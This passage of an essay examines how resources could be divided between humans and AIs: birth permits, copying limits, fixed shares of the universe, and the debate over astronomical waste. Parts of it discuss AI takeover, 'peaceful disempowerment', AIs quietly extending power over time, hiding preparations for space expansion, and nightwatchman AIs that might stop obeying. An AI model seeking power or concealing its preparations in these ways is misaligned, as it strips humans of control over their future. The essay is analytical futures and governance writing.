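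A reserved fund gives later children a better start by giving the first generation less. Suppose the four founders take 25 units each and put the other 100 into a fund. Each child receives 25 units, which return to the fund when that person dies. The 200 units can therefore support eight people at a time, which is enough for the six people in the first new generation but not for the ten in the second. Either two get nothing or all ten get 20, which is what equal redivision would have given them. A fixed fund therefore only postpones the shortage, and even a fund that received part of every newly settled star system would eventually fall behind a steadily growing population.

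The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth permits in his 1964 book *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*. Every woman would receive permits for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population constant, divided into units of a tenth of a child. Women could buy or sell these units, and anyone with ten could have a child. Boulding expected that rich people and those who especially wanted children would buy units from people who wanted fewer children.

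In the example, each of the four adults would get a permit for one child, so the next generation would also have four members, with 50 units each. If the growing family wanted four children, it would have to buy both of the other family's permits. The other family would then have no children, and each of the four children would still be born with a full portion.

David de la Croix and Axel Gosseries analysed such permits in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (2009). They found that poor families, who tend to have more children, may have to buy permits when the price is low but can gain by selling them if the price is high enough. They also considered the reverse scheme for a shrinking population, in which people who had too few children would have to buy exemptions.

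At today's birth rates, permits would cost almost nothing, because people want roughly enough children to replace themselves, or fewer. The scheme might restrict nobody for generations, and then only if population growth returned. But if people stopped dying of old age, a permit for every person would no longer keep the population constant. The authorities could issue a permit only when someone died or settlers reached new resources, and most people might wait centuries for a child.

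### Copies and the freedom to have children

Staged releases would give people a reason to copy themselves beforehand. Suppose ten billion people are waiting for a release of 10% of the reachable universe, which would give each of them a fifth of a Milky Way. If one person made 100 million copies of himself first, the copies would collect about 1% of the release, or 20 million Milky Ways. Fixing the list of recipients before announcing the release would prevent this the first time, but not for later releases, because everyone would know they were coming.

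One proposed solution is to count all copies of a person as a single holder and divide one share among them. The enforcer would need to find secret copies and decide how different a copy must become before it counts as someone else. A person could change each copy slightly so that it counts as a new person. Even copies made with no intent to cheat might have little in common after a century apart.

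People could also create many new minds that were not copies but shared their goals. Those who want to count copies as one holder answer that forcing such loyalty on new minds could violate the universal rights. But a creator might avoid force by designing thousands of possible minds and creating only those that would agree with him. It would be hard to ban this without interfering in normal family life, because ordinary parents also try to pass on their beliefs.

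Counting copies as one holder also leaves open who controls the portion. If the original keeps control, a copy has nothing of its own to live on and must obey the original, which comes close to the slavery that the universal rights forbid. If every copy can leave with an equal part, someone who makes 999 copies could end up with a thousandth of what he started with. That would discourage careless copying, but a reckless person could still leave a thousand people poor.

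A minimum endowment would protect the new minds better. Anyone who wanted to create a person would first have to set aside enough for that person to live on permanently. In the example of the two families, a minimum of 10 units would stop the growing family at ten members and take nothing from the steady one. If someone broke the rule, the enforcer could take the endowment from the creator. This would avoid deleting the illegal copy, which would kill a person who had done nothing wrong, or giving it a portion of other people's resources, which would reward the offence.

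If the same rule applied to ordinary parents, the rich could have thousands of children and the poor could have none. Everyone could instead have the right to one child, or two per couple, supported from common resources, and parents would have to provide the minimum endowment only for further children. Even that would restrict a freedom that many people consider basic. A United Nations conference in Tehran declared in 1968 that parents have a right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. Enforcement can also be severe. Under China's one-child policy, officials fined families that broke the rules and forced some women to have abortions or be sterilized.

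An enforcer could limit copying without touching anyone's body by refusing to supply computers to run the copies. Digital people might still object that copying is their way of having children and that they deserve the same freedom as everyone else. A limit on the rate of reproduction could treat digital and biological people alike, for example by allowing each person to create one new person per century. But if nobody died, the population would still double every century.

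## Would a fixed share stop later human expansion?

A human population that stayed the same size could live well on a small share of resources for a very long time. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity would still have lost almost all of its potential, because AIs would own nearly all of the reachable universe and would never have to give any of it up.

The essay does not expect these people to be unhappy. A superintelligence that decided to keep humanity would already have the best possible medicine and technology, so it could make human life about as good as the allotted resources allowed. It could also leave people some hard problems to solve. Extra matter is harder to provide, because AIs cannot use a star they have given to people.

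A fixed share of matter and energy can support only so much computing, which limits how many minds people could create and how far any of them could grow. Someone might spend a million years improving their mind and still never have the hardware to match the strongest AIs. A civilization with little stored energy would also have to shrink or end sooner after the last stars burned out. The essay calls this disempowerment because it would permanently limit what human minds could become, however pleasant their lives were.

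A fixed share may not severely limit the size of a single mind, because larger minds take longer to pass signals between their parts. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, so a computer as large as the planet could pass signals between its parts roughly as quickly as a brain does. Signals would take up to 17 minutes to cross a mind spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance, and years to cross one spread across neighbouring stars. The fastest-thinking minds would therefore probably stay within one star system. If so, giving each of eight billion people a star would let them grow about as large as any single fast-thinking AI, and would take only 3% of the Milky Way's stars. A guarantee of the Earth alone would allow far less growth.

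### Losing potential without losing lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that each of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives. Even if all future people were biological, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

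Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Toby Ord's estimate is similar. He calculates that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so losing 1% would take 50 million years. On this reckoning, a small share would be a minor loss if it lasted a thousand years but almost as bad as extinction if it lasted forever. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase to mean failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom's paper was about delay.

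Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2002 paper, he sorted such risks into four kinds, only one of which was sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into something much greater. In a "shriek", it develops, but only into a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly loses nearly everything its founders valued. People who lived comfortably on Earth while AIs took the galaxies would be in a crunch if they stayed as they were, or perhaps a shriek if they could improve themselves a little.

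However, AIs built on Earth are also Earth-originating intelligent life, so if they filled the galaxies with worthwhile lives, it is not clear that any potential would have been lost by Bostrom's wording. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* avoids this problem by counting AIs as part of humanity's future only if humans, after careful thought, would endorse them as a good part of it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AIs that took over would probably go on to build a civilization, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one.

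### How much more is a larger share worth?

A tiny share is a catastrophe only if extra resources keep adding a lot of value. Bostrom's argument assumes that a happy life counts equally no matter how many others exist or how far in the future it is lived. The table compares three ways value could depend on resources, taking the energy of all the reachable stars as the maximum. In the middle column, each tenfold increase over humanity's present energy use adds the same amount of value. In the last column, people get half of all possible value from ten times the energy they use today, and value rises much more slowly after that.

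| Humanity's permanent share | Value in proportion to resources | One step for each tenfold increase | Value that levels off early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10⁻³⁰ | 12% | 99.9% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 39% | Almost 100% |
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 1% of everything | 1% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The Earth scores low in the middle column, even though each extra unit of energy in that column adds less value than the one before. Someone who thinks the Earth is enough has to believe either that value almost stops rising as energy increases or that today's world is already worth a great deal. The middle column counts today's world as zero. If today's world were worth 30 steps instead, the Earth's sunlight would give people 53% of the maximum.

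Many people would say that their own wants level off early. People could sustainably use about a million watts of solar power each on Earth, around 400 times what the average person uses now. That would be plenty for a comfortable home, travel and the best medicine. Bostrom accepts that more money soon stops adding much to well-being today, noting that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of far more modest means. But nobody can yet buy a much greater mind or a life of a billion years, and Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether the benefit of these would fall off so quickly.

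He also argues that even if only a small part of what matters grows with resources, that part can come to outweigh the rest. Suppose that nearly all the value of life on Earth comes from things that level off, such as health and friendship, and only a millionth from the number of happy people. With 10³⁰ times the resources, that millionth would grow to 10²⁴ times the value of everything else. Someone could reject this argument by refusing to measure both kinds of value on the same scale, but they would then need another way to decide between them.

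Few people seem willing to accept everything that follows from valuing a society in proportion to its size. Suppose an excellent society could take a gamble with a 10% chance of making it 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. The average result would be twice as good as declining (0.1 × 20 = 2), so someone who thought value was proportional to size should take the gamble. Most people would refuse. But if value levels off as a society grows, then once there are enough happy people, saving another billion lives adds almost no value, which is also hard to accept.

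The value of a share could depend on how people use it as well as on its size. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "fussy" if it implies that few possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one. It argues that most plausible views are fussy, including those on which value has an upper limit. If that is right, people could miss most of the achievable value by using their share badly, whether they had one planet or a whole galaxy.

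### Which kinds of share leave room to expand?

A fixed amount of resources would prevent later expansion. People who owned the whole Milky Way would have enormous room, but they could never add a star to it. The same is true of a fixed fraction of something that already exists, such as an equal split of sunlight. *Splitting the Sun Equally* would let anyone leave for other stars, but that freedom would be of little use if AIs had reached them first.

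If humanity were guaranteed a fixed fraction of everything settled, it could keep expanding at least until settlers had reached everything they can. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humanity might have a share of the computing done throughout the reachable universe instead of a separate territory. People could then take part in life everywhere, though their total resources would still be limited to the same fraction.

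Any of these shares could be either a minimum or a maximum. A rule that guaranteed people at least the Earth would still let them settle or buy more, while a rule that confined them to the Earth would permanently prevent this. Most proposals specify how much AIs must leave for people but not whether people may acquire anything else, and this omission could matter more than the size of the share.

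Wealth can buy more space only while someone is selling it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers an auction of star systems, in which the richest bidders at the time could lock in their economic power. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups would get nearly everything. Either way, humanity's share would depend on when space was divided up. If humans owned 1% of all wealth at the time of the auction, they could buy roughly 1% of space. If dilution had halved their share ten times by then, they could buy about a thousandth of 1%. After the auction, they would depend on owners who might never want to sell. People who already held shares in a company that settled galaxies would not need to buy anything, as long as the company continued to recognize their shares.

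### Growth inside a closed boundary

A fixed share would limit humanity's matter and energy, but people could still learn to do more with them. By Bostrom's figures, simulating a mind would take about 40 watts, twice what a human brain uses. At that efficiency, computers running on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could support more than 200 trillion minds, or nearly 30,000 for each person now alive.

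Better computers could do more with the same energy, down to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second and each erases one bit, its minimum power use would be about 0.3 milliwatts, roughly 70,000 times less than the brain's 20 watts. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the possible improvement would be only 70-fold. An economy that grew by 2% a year purely by making computers more efficient would reach even the 70,000-fold limit in about 560 years.

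Colder computers release less heat for each bit they erase, but they need a larger surface to radiate it. A surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates 10,000 times less heat per square metre. To radiate all the Sun's energy at room temperature, a shell would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At a tenth of that temperature, it would have to be about 170 times the Earth's distance, well beyond Neptune. People confined to the Earth would have no space for such a shell. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle escape Landauer's limit, but they would tend to run slowly and would still have to erase information to correct errors.

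None of these improvements would help people catch up with AIs, which would have the same technology and far more energy. But culture needs very little technology or energy. A 300-page book contains about 500,000 characters, and with 26 letters and a space there are around 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible books of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, but the tiny fraction worth reading is still far more than any civilization could write, even one that owned a thousand galaxies. A boundary would therefore limit how much art and thought people can produce, but they could still produce new work as freely as anyone else.

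AIs could tell people about all their scientific discoveries without giving up any matter, although this would leave little for human scientists to find. A larger share of resources would not solve that, because AIs would probably make the important discoveries first anyway.

### Do AIs have claims of their own?

Some people think a world in which AIs own most things could be good, as long as nobody takes anything by force. Some who hold this view distinguish violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful case, people keep their rights and property and grow richer, but their share of wealth and influence falls because AIs produce so much more. Those who make this distinction compare people in the peaceful case to landowning aristocrats, many of whom prospered during the Industrial Revolution while their class lost its dominance.

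The argument also relies on the moral principle that it should not matter whether a mind is biological. Parents let their children grow up, become independent and perhaps become more powerful than their parents. If an AI has the same abilities that entitle an adult to freedom, it seems arbitrary to refuse it the same chance. People would be horrified if someone genetically engineered a child to serve its parents for life and rewrote its mind whenever it wanted something else, even if it only wanted to collect paperclips. Many researchers describe an AI's proper relationship to humans in similar terms.

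Defenders of this view expect advanced AIs to have rich and varied goals, and probably experiences that matter morally. They accept that people should grant AIs freedom gradually, since nobody has much experience of how AIs would use it. They would also restrict AIs that proved dangerous, as societies restrict violent people.

If AIs count morally, humans would have a weak case for keeping the whole universe. But equal treatment does not obviously entitle AIs to almost all of it, because someone has to decide how many AIs to create. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that a rule of one vote per AI would give most political power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Dividing the stars equally among individuals would also reward rapid copying. They also stress that nobody yet knows which AIs, if any, are conscious, so people could give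 away galaxies to machines that experience nothing.

Peaceful disempowerment need not rule out later human expansion. Its defenders imagine people uploading and enhancing their minds to join the new economy, much as an aristocrat's grandson could start a factory. A small permanent share would prevent this if it left people without enough matter to grow. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects mainly to people never being able to catch up, rather than to AIs starting out ahead. Letting any person who wanted to grow obtain resources on the same terms as an AI would answer much of this objection, even if humans as a group owned very little.

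### Can people accept little now and claim more later?

People might accept a small share at first if they could reopen the question once they understood it better. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying space settlement and restricting early claims to space resources. Countries could ban certain uses, require international approval, or agree on rules that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

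That last trigger would leave little time to negotiate. If industry in space doubled every year, it would grow from 1% of the size of the Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven years, or in just over two years if it doubled every four months.

Forethought also suggests putting an expiry date on major new laws and institutions, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

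An expiry date could also remove humanity's protection. If a guarantee of the Earth lapsed after 20 years, people would have to ask for it again from AIs that had grown much stronger. An AI economy that doubled every year would be a million times larger by then. It would be safer to make the guaranteed minimum permanent and let only the limits on human claims expire. The ban on settling new stars should also stay in force until everyone agrees on a replacement. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a race to settle them could let the talks fail.

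Forethought mentions that a law could expire after a set amount of computing instead of a set number of years. This would suit minds that think much faster than people, but it would work badly for a human claim. If the amount of computing doubled every year, about half of all the computing ever done would have happened in the last year. AIs could bring the deadline forward by running more computers, leaving people less time to prepare.

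The early years could settle the outcome well before any permanent rule existed. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a government that can initially secure its power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more, until nobody can remove it. AIs that accepted a temporary division of space could extend their power in the same way without breaking any promise.

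Countries may find it easier to agree about questions that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Space governance*. Forethought thinks an otherwise ordinary space law could, without much opposition, include a clause making any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. The officials involved apparently regard rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as very unlikely, so they have little reason to object, but also little reason to plan how to enforce the clause.

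### Why early settlement would be hard to undo

A promise to reconsider the shares later means little if someone has already taken the available star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a settled star system to be much easier to defend than to attack, so its first owners could keep it indefinitely. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and has kept much of that land through repeated political upheavals. In space, a temporary lead in technology could bring much larger and more permanent gains.

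Sending the first settlers would take little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. This is a theoretical minimum that excludes launch losses and the fuel needed for braking. By the same calculation, a single probe needs about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours. A ban would therefore have to prevent even small launches. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a country could slowly and secretly build up industry in space until it was too large to stop. An AI could presumably hide its preparations even better.

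Calling the probes back would be slow. A radio message travels at the speed of light, so it gains only 1% of light speed on a probe travelling at 99%. If people changed their minds 20 years after a launch, their message would reach the probe about 2,000 years after the launch. If they took 1,000 years to decide, the message would reach it after about 100,000 years. Over intergalactic distances, the expansion of space could prevent the message from arriving. A second fleet travelling at the same speed as the first would never catch up.

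This assumes that settled stars are easy to defend, and one informal estimate puts the probability of that at around 80%. If attackers had the advantage instead, ownership of the stars could change hands again, but it would pass to the strongest AIs, not to humans with a tiny share.

Probes sent to settle other star systems would need instructions to protect humanity's claim from the start. Nightwatchman AIs could hold each new system's resources in reserve until people decided how to divide them, so settlement could begin before that decision. But humanity's claim would then depend on those AIs continuing to obey their instructions.

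*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* proposes not creating the rivals yet. It argues that humanity could spend a thousand years developing superintelligence and still settle the reachable universe afterwards. Some other disaster might strike first, but the paper argues that nearly all the serious dangers on that timescale would be man-made, and that a world able to enforce such a pause could probably prevent those too. That inference seems hasty, since a world could control large computing centres and still fail to stop a small group from making a dangerous virus.

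Nearly everyone alive today would also die before a pause that long ended, unless medicine could stop ageing without superintelligence. The essay suggests that people who raise this concern may not be entirely serious, because so few of them arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival. But they may doubt that freezing works. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people whose main duty is to those who already exist should give real weight to speed, because someone who dies of old age gains nothing from galaxies settled a thousand years later.
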